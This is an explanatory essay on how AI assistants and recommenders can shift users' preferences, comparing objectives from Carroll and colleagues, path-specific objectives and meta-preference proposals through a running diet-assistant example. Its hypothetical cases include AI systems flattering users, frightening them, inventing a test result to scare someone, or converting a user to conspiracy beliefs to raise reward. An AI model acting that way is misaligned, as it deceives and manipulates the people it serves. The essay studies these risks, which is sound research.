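Many people in a quarrel want both to be right and to reconcile, so the replies may have strengthened one desire and weakened the other. The experiments measured people's stated beliefs and intentions immediately after the conversation, but did not track whether they later apologised. Someone who left the conversation feeling vindicated could still have contacted the other person the next day.

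Of the studies of real people, this one comes closest to linking an effect to an incentive, because the replies that changed people's minds also earned higher ratings. A developer who trained on those ratings would push the model toward such replies. But people may simply enjoy agreement and rate it highly, with the change of mind as a side effect. Comparing flattering replies that change people's minds with equally flattering ones that don't could separate the two explanations. If both got the same ratings, the training would reward the flattery and not the change itself. Under the broad definition by Carroll and colleagues, there could still be an influence incentive in that case, but only if every top-rated way of talking to people also changed them.

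Ratings given at the end of a conversation also leave out what happens next. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, looked for traces of later consequences in *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage*, published in January 2026. Its researchers ran automated classifiers on about 1.5 million conversations to find cases in which Claude might lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. For example, a user might act against their values by asking Claude to write a message to a partner and sending it word for word.

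Severe cases were rare, occurring in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type. Users rated conversations with the potential for this kind of harm more favourably than usual. But ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that the user had adopted Claude's value judgement or acted on its advice in a harmful way.

The study compares ratings from different conversations, not two ratings by the same person, so it doesn't show that people changed their minds once the consequences arrived. The lower ratings may also partly reflect how the cases were found. Regret is one of the signs that reveal such a case, since users who are happy with the message they sent have less reason to come back and discuss it. The study also relied on what users chose to write and had no comparison group, so it can't establish that Claude caused a change in anyone's values.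 Some users had asked to be told what to do.

Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it were an exception to the pattern, and still rated their conversations favourably. People who adopt a false belief often don't get the quick feedback they might get after sending a cruel message. If Alice's assistant had persuaded her that doctors exaggerate the risks of fast food, she would have no reason to lower her rating until she got a bad blood test result.

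## Objectives that limit a system's influence on preferences

If an assistant persuades Alice that doctors exaggerate, her ratings stay high and so does its reward. Designers could avoid rewarding this persuasion by scoring the assistant with preferences it can't influence, such as the ones she held before she used it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Real-time reward, final reward and a planning horizon of one step can all reward influence, while the other five try to limit it.

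### Scoring by the preferences Alice started with

*Initial reward* scores every step by θ₀, the state of mind the person was in when the system learned their preferences:

U = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t from 0 to H − 1.

Designers get roughly this objective if they learn a model of someone's reward once and then train a system to maximise that reward over many steps. Suppose Alice's assistant uses a model learned in the week she began the diet. Soothing her worries now doesn't increase its reward, because that model still scores eating burgers badly even if she is content.

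The drawback is *lock-in*, which means holding a person to the preferences they had when the system learned them. If Alice's doctor clears her in June to eat what she likes, the assistant will keep refusing burgers. Lock-in is worse when the initial preferences were bad. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, ten steps of conspiracy videos score 1,000 and ten steps of doing nothing score −1,000. If he stopped believing them by chance, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him back. Retraining the model regularly may not help, because if the system has kept Bob believing in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more conspiracy videos.

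An objective that ignores changes in preferences can still give the system a reason to cause them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it at −10. Initial reward ignores those scores and judges each step by his original ambition, which counts every step as a poet as a success. The best policy is therefore to push him into poetry and keep him there. The objective doesn't reward the change in Derek's preferences, but the assistant can't make him a poet without causing it.

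Carroll and colleagues claim only that it seems wrong to keep a person constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer holds. Someone could defend the assistant by saying that Derek never expected poetry to make him happy, but that doesn't address this claim. Alice could end up in a similar position, since an assistant that enforced her diet until she dreaded every meal would still score perfectly by her first-week preferences.

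In another example, the assistant changes someone's goal to satisfy the old one. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. Judged by his initial preferences, his score rises from −1 to 0. Judged by the preferences he has after being frightened, it is −5.

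### Scoring by the preferences Alice would have had

Designers can avoid some lock-in by letting the standard move as the person would have moved without the system. The *natural shift* objective weights each reward function by the probability that the person would have held it at that step under π₀, the policy of doing nothing:

U = Σ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t and all states of mind θ.

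If Alice would have dropped the diet in June anyway, the assistant stops enforcing it in June. The safe-shift penalty in the recommender simulations used both this standard and initial preferences.

This objective doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have stayed an ambitious man who writes no poems, so his preferences have no natural shift, and the assistant again makes him a poet. The objective also doesn't account for damage the system does to a person's trust. In the earlier clickbait example, a user whose default was a news feed would have stayed trusting. By that trusting user's scores, ten steps of clickbait earn 100 and ten steps of news earn 60, so the objective favors clickbait, even though the actual, disillusioned user's scores for it total only 19.

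A change in preferences isn't good just because it would have happened without the system. *Moral Change or Noise?* separates legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. For example, people's later choices about kidney allocation deserve more weight if they changed because people had thought harder, but the earlier choices deserve more if people had since stopped considering all the information. The natural shift objective, which scores a system by the preferences a person would have had without it, follows both kinds of change. It also gives an assistant no credit for helping someone form better preferences than those. If Alice discovered through her assistant that she loves lentils, the assistant would still be scored by the preferences of an Alice who had never tried them.

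### Removing the route through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reach a similar objective by tracing causes. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what they want it to be like and a system that tried to influence it could easily do harm. A person's preferences are their main example. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, and say a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over Alice's preferences if the arrows lead from its action to her preferences and from there to its reward.

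A *path-specific objective* excludes a system's influence on a person's preferences from the calculation of its reward. An ordinary system chooses the action *a* with the highest U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is how the person's preferences develop after that action. A system with a path-specific objective uses U(a, Z(ā)) instead, where ā is a default action. It still counts every other effect of its action, but calculates the reward as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have under the default.

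Suppose that Alice would normally score soup at 5 and a burger at 2, and that seeing a picture of fries raises her score for the burger to 10. An ordinary assistant shows her the picture and orders the burger, for a score of 10. Under the path-specific objective, the same plan scores only 2, because the burger is judged by the preferences Alice would have had without seeing the picture. The assistant therefore orders soup, which scores 5.

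The assistant can still respond to cravings that it didn't cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so, while an agent trained on the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put and takes the long path. But if the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Likewise, if a colleague walks past Alice's desk with fries and she now badly wants a burger, the assistant can order one.

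The agent responds the same way to its own accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then used the open path. An assistant that had accidentally caused a craving would treat it as Alice's current preference and try to satisfy it. The assistant would have no reason to cause cravings deliberately or to undo the ones it had caused by accident.

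### Side effects that nobody rewarded

Removing a system's incentive to change preferences makes it safe only if those preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to make them worse. To test what happens when preferences aren't stable, Farquhar and colleagues reused Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, in which readers grow more interested in whatever topic they see. The team treated readers' interests as delicate but let the system build loyalty. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

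Context swapping, which moves each learner between copies of the environment, reduced the drift in readers' interests early in training but increased it later, because it had made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender tends to show readers the same topic repeatedly, and their interests moved faster when it did. Interests moved somewhat even when the recommender chose topics at random.

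A recommender of this kind could change Alice's preferences even if doing so doesn't increase its reward. If burger reviews suit her best tonight, it shows them, and by next week she likes them more. Carroll and colleagues' broad definition still counts this as an influence incentive if every best policy has this effect. They chose that definition partly because of this simulation, since many real settings do not appear stable.

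Stability is hard to prove. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, because people encounter many different influences and most can think critically about them. But in the experiment on X's feed, about seven weeks of algorithmic ranking moved some opinions, which is a reason not to count on this stability.

### What "without the system" means

The natural shift objective and the path-specific objective both need an estimate of how preferences would have developed under some default. An experiment usually can't supply one for a path-specific objective over several steps, because nobody can show Alice the picture and also observe how her week would have gone if it hadn't affected her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on models, and designers can choose to simulate a default policy they trust, assume a rule for how preferences usually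 change, or hold preferences where they are now. The simulated policy did slightly better than the other baselines in the news simulation, where the researchers had written the rules for how readers change.

Alice has used feeds for years, so "without the system" could mean several things. If it means switching the feed off tonight, the baseline starts from tastes that the feed helped to form, and she still follows her six burger channels, much as X users kept following the same activists. If it means that she had never used a feed, the baseline describes a hypothetical Alice, and few people like her exist to supply the data. And if one feed disappeared, she would probably open another, which might mean more time on the delivery app.

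The choice of default also determines which system counts as influencing people. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use a news feed as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait instead, disillusionment would have counted as readers' natural state, and a recommender that preserved their trust would have counted as changing them.

Other people complicate the baseline further. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* considers a population whose values shift with culture, generations and events, rather than a single user. If Alice's sister and colleagues all use the same assistant, a baseline that removes it only from Alice still includes its influence on what they recommend to her.

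### Leaving preferences as they would have been

Instead of changing which preferences do the scoring, designers could forbid influence outright. The *constrained* objective of Carroll and colleagues maximises real-time reward, but only over policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

Each sequence of states of mind the person could pass through must be exactly as likely as if the system had done nothing. This protects Derek. It also protects Bob, since one conspiracy video would put him in a state he would not otherwise enter.

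The constraint also rules out nearly everything else. In this model, a person's state of mind includes hunger, so an assistant that brings Alice dinner breaks the constraint. Leaving hunger out would not be enough, because a recipe she enjoys or a fact she learns also changes how she judges the next meal. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

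The constraint also conflicts with Alice's original request. She asked for help eating better, and the most lasting help would be to make her enjoy healthy food. But if she would have kept craving burgers on her own, the assistant has to leave that craving exactly as strong as it was. The constraint causes the same problem in teaching and therapy, which are largely meant to change the person.

Allowing small departures from the natural path would make the objective more usable. Designers would then have to decide how much influence counts as small and in which direction it may go.

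### Choosing the correct preference in advance

If designers decide that Alice's real preference is the diet, they can write θ* for the state of mind in which she holds it and maximise Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*. They place the donut-shop learner of Evans and colleagues in this category because it is designed to infer a true preference from behaviour modelled as partly biased.

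This objective can be used only after someone has chosen which of Alice's wants should win, and making that choice was the original problem. If the choice is right, there is little to object to in the score. Philosophers have proposed ways to define the right choice. Roderick Firth's ideal observer is omniscient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition uses what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. In practice, the designers would have to guess what an omniscient Alice would say about dinner, because no assistant can ask her.

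A correct guess would not make the assistant's methods acceptable either. The objective scores dinners by the diet's reward function, so unless that function also penalises fear and deception, the assistant can score well by inventing a test result to frighten Alice into eating salad. Derek's case also arises again, since an assistant that privileges his ambition makes him into someone who doesn't share it.

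### Improvements that every version of Alice accepts

The remaining objective avoids choosing a winner by giving each preference a veto. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns when the reward function R_θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable state of mind θ,

where "reachable" means that the person could come to be in that state under some policy. Everyone Alice could become must rate the assistant's behaviour at least as highly as its doing nothing. The objective, *ParetoUD*, selects a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is at least as good by every reward function and better by one.

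Carroll and colleagues relate ParetoUD to a debate about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, and proposed that the person must agree both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every state the person might reach. Soothing Alice out of her diet fails this extended test, because she objects to it under the preferences she had when she made the first request.

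An AI system's influence on a person's preferences can pass the test. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Persuasion toward either career passes because the undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome.

For Alice, suppose that she eats leftovers if the assistant does nothing, and that her two wants score its dinners as follows.

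| Dinner | By the craving | By the diet |
|---|---|---|
| Leftovers (the assistant does nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| Burger | 10 | −10 |
| Salad | −2 | 5 |
| One burger for every three salads, average per dinner | 1 | 1.25 |

Burgers every night fail on the diet scores and salads every night fail on the craving scores, but the mixed plan beats leftovers on both, so there is room for a bargain. This result doesn't depend on comparing the two scales. Multiplying every craving score by 100, or adding 1,000 to each, would not change which plans pass.

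Now suppose that when she craves a burger, she can't stand salad and scores it at −10. For a mixed plan to be at least as good as leftovers, at least half the dinners must be burgers according to her craving's scores, but at most a third can be according to her diet's. No plan satisfies both, so the assistant can only leave her with leftovers. ParetoUD can therefore do less when the inner conflict is sharper, although a sharply conflicted person may be the one who most needs help.

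Even when a bargain is possible, the rule doesn't determine its terms. With the scores in the table, a plan passes if it serves burgers at anywhere from one in six dinners to one in three, and no passing plan scores higher than another on both wants. All the gain goes to the diet at one in six and to the craving at one in three. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could borrow rules for fair division from social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences.

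Doing nothing can also take a side. In the original story, Alice asks for fast food, and inaction amounts to refusing it, which is what her diet calls for. When inaction is the standard, no other response can match refusal, so the rule favors the diet. If Alice had instead set up a standing order for burgers that arrived unless the assistant cancelled it, the same rule would favor letting them arrive.

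The veto also extends to versions of Alice that will never exist. If the assistant could make her hate vegetables, the Alice who would hate them can veto tonight's salad. A more persuasive assistant could change her preferences in more ways, so it may have fewer permissible actions than a less persuasive one.

The test can still pass something that looks like manipulation. Carroll and colleagues list frightening Charlie about dehydration as an optimal policy under ParetoUD, and mark it as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units of water than one. The anxious Charlie scores both amounts while anxious, so his anxiety lowers both scores equally and never counts against the policy. In this framework, a reward function can score what the system does and what happens in the world, but not changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues name this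 as a limitation, and suggest explicitly modeling people's preferences about such changes.

### Limits on how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for collapsing into inaction, and argues that inaction always passes the test. That alone is harmless, because ParetoUD chooses inaction only when no other option that passes is better. The stronger complaint is that, in real life, there would often be no better option that passes.

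The paper proposes to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how their preferences may develop. One limit concerns *inner coherence*. The paper treats a person as having layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values, and measures how far the layers disagree at each step. The discounted total must stay below a tolerance:

Σ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε, summed over the steps t,

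where D is the disagreement, sₜ is the situation, including what the person believes, and γ sets how much later conflict counts.

This addresses inner conflict more directly than the eight objectives do, but it doesn't protect either side. Suppose that Alice's urges favour burgers over salad by 90% to 10% and her commitments favour salad by the same margin. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures the paper suggests, puts their disagreement at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement falls to 0.01 whether the assistant shifts her commitments to 80% burgers or her urges to 80% salad. In the paper's example, a person revises a work goal so that it serves a deeper commitment to family, but giving up the commitment to family would also reduce the measured disagreement.

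Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when they look back from their final preferences. The soothed Alice easily meets this requirement, for the same reason that she maximises final reward. *Constructive Alignment* also proposes limits on manipulation and a requirement that influence keep people's beliefs well grounded, and these would have to exclude her case. The paper presents the framework as a sketch and a starting point, and someone would still have to choose each tolerance.

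### Eight objectives compared

The table below shows what the best policy does under each objective in three of the examples by Carroll and colleagues. Bob starts in his natural state, and the system plans far enough ahead that converting him can raise its total reward.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader of a news feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
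| Final reward | Converts him | Urges poetry until the last step | News |
| One-step horizon | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait while the reader trusts it |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shift | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the preference chosen | Depends on the preference chosen | Depends on the preference chosen |
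| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harmful influence in all three cases, and both do so by choosing the default each time. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they studied either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers must balance these two problems, either by adding value only where it is unambiguous or by judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

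The examples are small and were built to show that each objective can fail. They don't indicate how often it would fail in use, or prove that no better objective exists. But they assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it, so better data about Alice would not remove the difficulty.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that an assistant might make acceptable trade-offs without an optimal objective. When the preferences of friends, children or patients change, people usually help them in ways that others find acceptable, without a theory of which self to serve. Societies also hold elections, although mathematicians have proved that no voting rule has every property one would want.

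The comparison with friends is encouraging about the system's goal, but less so about its training. A friend who helps Alice with her diet doesn't try thousands of ways of talking to her and keep whichever scores best. A system trained that way will find the cases its objective handles badly if exploiting them raises its score.

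## Letting the person say which preference should win

Alice asked her assistant to change how she eats. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence may even be the main thing educational assistants and therapy chatbots offer. But an objective that scores only Alice's dinners doesn't account for which changes in herself she wants. Several writers propose getting that information from her.

### Asking before changing someone

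Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that designers can't tell welcome preference shifts from manipulative ones just by tracing their causes. A recommender might lead two people to like long documentaries, and one might be glad of the change while the other regrets it. They differ in their meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin call Alice's enjoyment of burgers a "righteous pleasure" if she is happy that she enjoys them and a "guilty pleasure" if she wishes she didn't.

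Alice may be content to keep burgers as a guilty pleasure, so identifying them as one isn't enough to decide what a recommender should do. The recommender also needs her to say what she wants to like in the future. One of the authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to start enjoying them.

The system must also ask Alice how she is willing to be influenced. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call a preference about how one's preferences are changed a "preference-change preference" in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Alice might welcome recipes but object to frightening videos about heart disease, even if both would leave her equally fond of salad.

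Ashton and Franklin describe two ways to use such answers. Before showing an item, the recommender would predict how it might change the user's preferences and ask whether the user is comfortable with that, much as film classifications warn viewers. The recommender would also show users what it had learned about them. If it infers from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, but they say this doesn't match their preferences more broadly, it can treat the viewing as an anomaly.

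The authors have not built such a system, and predicting preference changes would be difficult. In the simulation with preferences on a circle, the learned model was much less accurate about the harmful recommender than about the safer one. Asking about one item at a time could also miss gradual change. Each burger review might shift Alice's tastes so little that she agrees to all fifty, even though she would have refused had the app described their combined effect.

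### What clicks leave out

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) explains why a recommender would need to ask people which preference should win. He argues that recommenders weaken *volitional alignment*, the fit between the desires that move people and the desires they want to be moved by. Frankfurt called this kind of wanting a second-order desire. Recommenders weaken the fit, according to Brown, because they learn from clicks, likes and viewing time, and the same behaviour can reflect very different attitudes.

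Suppose Alice is scrolling through videos and stays on one for twelve seconds. She may want more like it, or it may have caught her eye even though she thinks such videos waste her time. She may have hated it, or stopped scrolling because someone spoke to her. The recommender records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to show her similar videos.

Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula for social media posts. It adds the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, then subtracts points for likely fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. If burger reviews and cooking lessons score equally on everything else, whichever holds Alice's attention longer ranks higher, because the formula counts viewing time but not whether she was glad she watched.

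This argument is convincing for clicks and viewing time, but some behaviour reveals second-order desires. Brown himself cites the experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which most participants set binding limits on their apps. Setting such a limit is good evidence of which desire a person wants to win. Platforms could learn more about second-order desires by giving users more ways to act on them.

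Most of Brown's remedies let the person say which preference should win. Platforms could survey users about what they want to see or let them choose feeds run by outside organisations, an arrangement called *middleware*. They could also offer *conversational recommenders*, which users instruct in ordinary language. Brown acknowledges that many users ignore the controls platforms already provide, but notes that this finding doesn't cover the more ambitious proposals.

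He also wants recommenders to explain their choices, because people learn about themselves from what they are shown. He cites a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. Too much control could prevent such discoveries.

Asking people what they want has limits too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as textual signs of the seven qualities. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared stated and revealed preferences for help with emails. The correlation was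 only 0.11 among people comfortable with AI and −0.55 among people uncomfortable with it, so the second group's choices tended to contradict what they had said.

A mismatch between words and choices doesn't show which one the system should follow, and that is what it has to decide when someone is conflicted. Alice may also be better at saying which of her wants should win than at describing what she likes in an email. But the findings are a reason for her assistant to ask about particular dinners as well as health in general.

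### How many levels to ask about

In an early post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong considers how a learner might use people's views of their own preferences. The learner would start with the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and correct them for bias. Something would count as a bias only if the person, at some level, considered it one. For example, Alice might not want worry to affect her choices, or might want her decisions to be more consistent over time.

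One difficulty is that people make reasonable exceptions to their own rules. Armstrong retells a story about a diner who chooses apple pie over blueberry, then hears that there is also cherry and switches to blueberry. Many people would want to avoid this, so they might endorse a rule that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, because removing the largest slice would change the guest's choice. The learner needs a still higher preference that allows this exception, or it will make the guest rude.

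Armstrong assumes that higher levels of preference overrule lower ones. This creates a regress, because if Alice's view of her cravings needs the approval of a higher view, that higher view may need approval too. Armstrong stops three levels above ordinary preferences because an endless series might not converge. In practice, the series may be short, since Alice probably has no opinion about her opinion of burgers until somebody asks. The learner could stop when she has nothing more to say, although its questions might prompt her to form another opinion.

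The rule that the higher level always wins is harder to defend. Armstrong had doubts about it, because a desire to stop procrastinating is good unless following it reduces imagination too much. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, later wrote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. This seems right, but the learner must then compare the strength of Alice's craving with that of her wish to resist it, which again requires a common scale.

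### Keeping change within limits

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as regulating how a person's preferences develop. They use ideas from control theory, which studies how to steer systems that change over time. They also separate preferences into four layers:

- **Short-term wants:** Alice wants a burger now.
- **Instrumental goals:** she wants to cook at home because it will improve her health.
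- **Identity:** she wants to be someone who keeps to a plan.
- **Values:** she cares about health and about enjoying life.

At each step *t*, their model tracks the state of the world *x*, the person's preferences θ and their beliefs *b*. The next state depends on these, on the AI's action *a*, and on the interaction design *m*, which covers how the system presents options and asks questions:

P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

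Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state, but separating the two lets designers ask whether Alice turned to burgers because she believed something false or because she had grown used to eating them. Separating *a* from *m* helps show who is responsible, since the AI's learned policy may choose which dinner to suggest, but people at the company decide whether every suggestion comes with a photograph.

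The system must meet five conditions while maximising estimated well-being. Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, but propose them for everyone instead of asking each person.

| Condition | Requirement | Possible measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between layers low | Disagreement between the choices each layer favours | A way to observe each layer |
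| Reflective endorsement | Avoid a course of events the person later rejects | The person's judgement at the end | How to obtain that judgement |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast preferences shift | Distance from preferences under a baseline policy | The right baseline and limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors that shape preferences | Accuracy of the person's beliefs or forecasts | Reliable evidence on disputed facts |
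| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep the person's options open when their preferences are unclear | How strongly the person's actions affect later outcomes | A formal constraint |

Bounded influence limits each Δ(t), the distance at step *t* between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline policy, and separately limits their sum. Suppose Alice would choose salad over a burger 40% of the time without the assistant, but 45%, 50% and 55% of the time in three successive weeks with it. The distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, for a total of 0.30.

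Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but their formula measures the total distance from the baseline at each step. A limit of 0.10 would therefore allow a jump of 10 percentage points in the first week but forbid the third week of Alice's gradual change.

Using expected preferences can also hide influence. If an assistant were equally likely to push Alice 30 points toward salad or 30 points toward burgers, her expected preference would stay at the baseline, and the formula would show no influence. Similarly, the learner in Armstrong and colleagues' chess example could manipulate its goal without changing the average.

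The measure is an average, so designers could estimate it by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves, but they couldn't observe it for Alice alone.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest condition to measure where good evidence exists. Suppose Alice estimates the chance that her blood test result will be bad, and it is. The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.09 and one of 30% has an error of 0.49. The assistant's reassurance would fail the condition if many such comparisons showed that it made forecasts worse, but it would pass if it left her forecast unchanged and made her stop caring about the result.

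### When the system can influence the answer

Giving more weight to Alice's considered view also gives a system more to gain by influencing it. A recommender that needs her consent could first change her meta-preferences, then change her tastes with her approval. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this risk and say nobody knows how easy changing meta-preferences this way would be. Armstrong points out that an AI could also influence what people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. Alice might answer differently if asked whether she wants help staying healthy than if asked whether she wants the assistant to interfere with her dinner.

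Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A chronic illness might change someone's wish to be healthy, but a nearby fast-food restaurant could change only what they want to eat now. This is plausible for a restaurant, but an assistant can talk to Alice every day. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites research in which brief AI-generated conversations reduced deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, with effects lasting at least two months. Those were beliefs, not meta-preferences, and weakening them may have been beneficial. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that deeply held views are safe from influence.

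Armstrong suggests learning from data the AI can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But this would miss anything Alice had decided since, and a year of dinners may contain little evidence of her meta-preferences. He also considers estimating what she would have endorsed that year if asked. The estimate would depend on which hypothetical questions the AI chose. Designers could reduce this problem by having other people write the questions and by making the assistant's reward independent of the answers.

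### When the considered view causes harm

Alice's reflective side can also be wrong. Suppose she fully endorses a diet so strict that it makes her ill. Her hunger would then be a better guide than her meta-preference, and an assistant that always followed her meta-preference would help her harm herself. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a therapy chatbot learns its goal from a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have questioned them.

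Franklin and colleagues point out that preferring calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, so Alice may not want the assistant to follow what she would choose if she were calm and well informed. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments, and the paper cites research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

Reflection can also start from a mistake about oneself. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed shows her a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she behaves like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the platform may have chosen the content because of where she lives. Alice might similarly take a feed full of burgers as proof that she has no self-control, when she sees them because she lives above a burger restaurant.

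Better explanations would help Farah, and accurate information would help Alice if she mistakenly believed that her diet was healthy. But explanations and information may not help Alice if she knows the risks and still wants to continue. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a person with how they would develop without intervention is not enough in cases such as addiction, where intervention may be needed to preserve the person's agency. The designers would then need an outside standard, such as medical advice, and Alice would no longer have the final say. If they applied that standard only to serious harm, she would at least still make most of her own choices.

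### Holding Alice to an earlier decision

Alice's first request was a *commitment device*, a restriction that people place on their own later choices. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models some of these devices as deleting options, as when a deadline removes the option of doing a task later. A commitment device is useful when a person's later choice reflects only impatience, but at seven o'clock Alice may believe she has changed her mind.

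The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes basing decisions on a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. This would stop Alice's earlier self from controlling every later decision, but someone must still choose the weights.

A simple model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* can show what happens when an assistant gives too much weight to the past. At each step, the assistant's record of a user's values moves toward the user's current values by a fraction λ of the gap, and the user's values move toward the record by a fraction α of the gap. If nothing else influences the user, the two eventually meet.

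Suppose Alice's commitment to the diet has fallen from 1 to 0 for good reasons, but the assistant's record still says 1. If the assistant shifts her commitment toward the record at rate α, and the record shifts toward her commitment at rate λ, the two meet at α/(α + λ). When α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, they meet at 0.8, so the assistant has largely restored her commitment to a diet she had given up. When α is 0.05 and λ is 0.2, they meet at 0.2. Updating the record quickly therefore protects Alice's change of mind, but it also makes the record more sensitive to passing cravings.

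People also differ in how much commitment they want. In a survey reported in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents were generally positive about setting their preferences in advance, but their opinions varied. An assistant could therefore make such a commitment optional.

### An example design for Alice

The following design is an untested illustration. When Alice asks for help with her diet, the assistant asks what it should do if she later wants fast food. She tells it not to order any for her, and to wait a day before lifting this rule if she cancels it. She can still order fast food herself. She allows recipes and reminders, forbids scare stories, and sets the rule to expire after three months. The assistant stores these instructions separately from what it infers from her orders, and its reward doesn't depend on which instructions she gives.

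On Thursday at seven, she asks for a burger. The assistant asks whether anything has changed since she made the rule. It drops the rule immediately if her doctor has cleared her to eat what she likes, but applies the one-day wait if she is just hungry.

The hyperbolic discounting model shows how a day's wait could help. Suppose *k* is 1, a burger is worth 6 points when she eats it, and skipping it brings a health benefit worth 40 points ten days later. At seven o'clock, the burger is worth 6 to her and the health benefit about 3.6, so she wants the burger. But when she considers tomorrow's dinner, the burger is worth 3 and the health benefit about 3.3, so she keeps the rule. If she no longer cares much about the diet and values the health benefit at only 10, the burger is worth more to her on both days, so she cancels the rule.

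Franklin and colleagues discuss how companies use delays and needless complications for their own benefit. Alice's delay differs because she chose it, and the assistant should make it equally easy for her to choose no delay next time.

One morning a month, the assistant shows Alice what it has inferred from her behaviour, such as her habit of ordering burgers after late meetings, and asks whether she wants it to act on this. If she reports that the diet is making her ill, the assistant stops enforcing it and suggests that she see her doctor. The designers chose this safeguard, and she can't turn it off.

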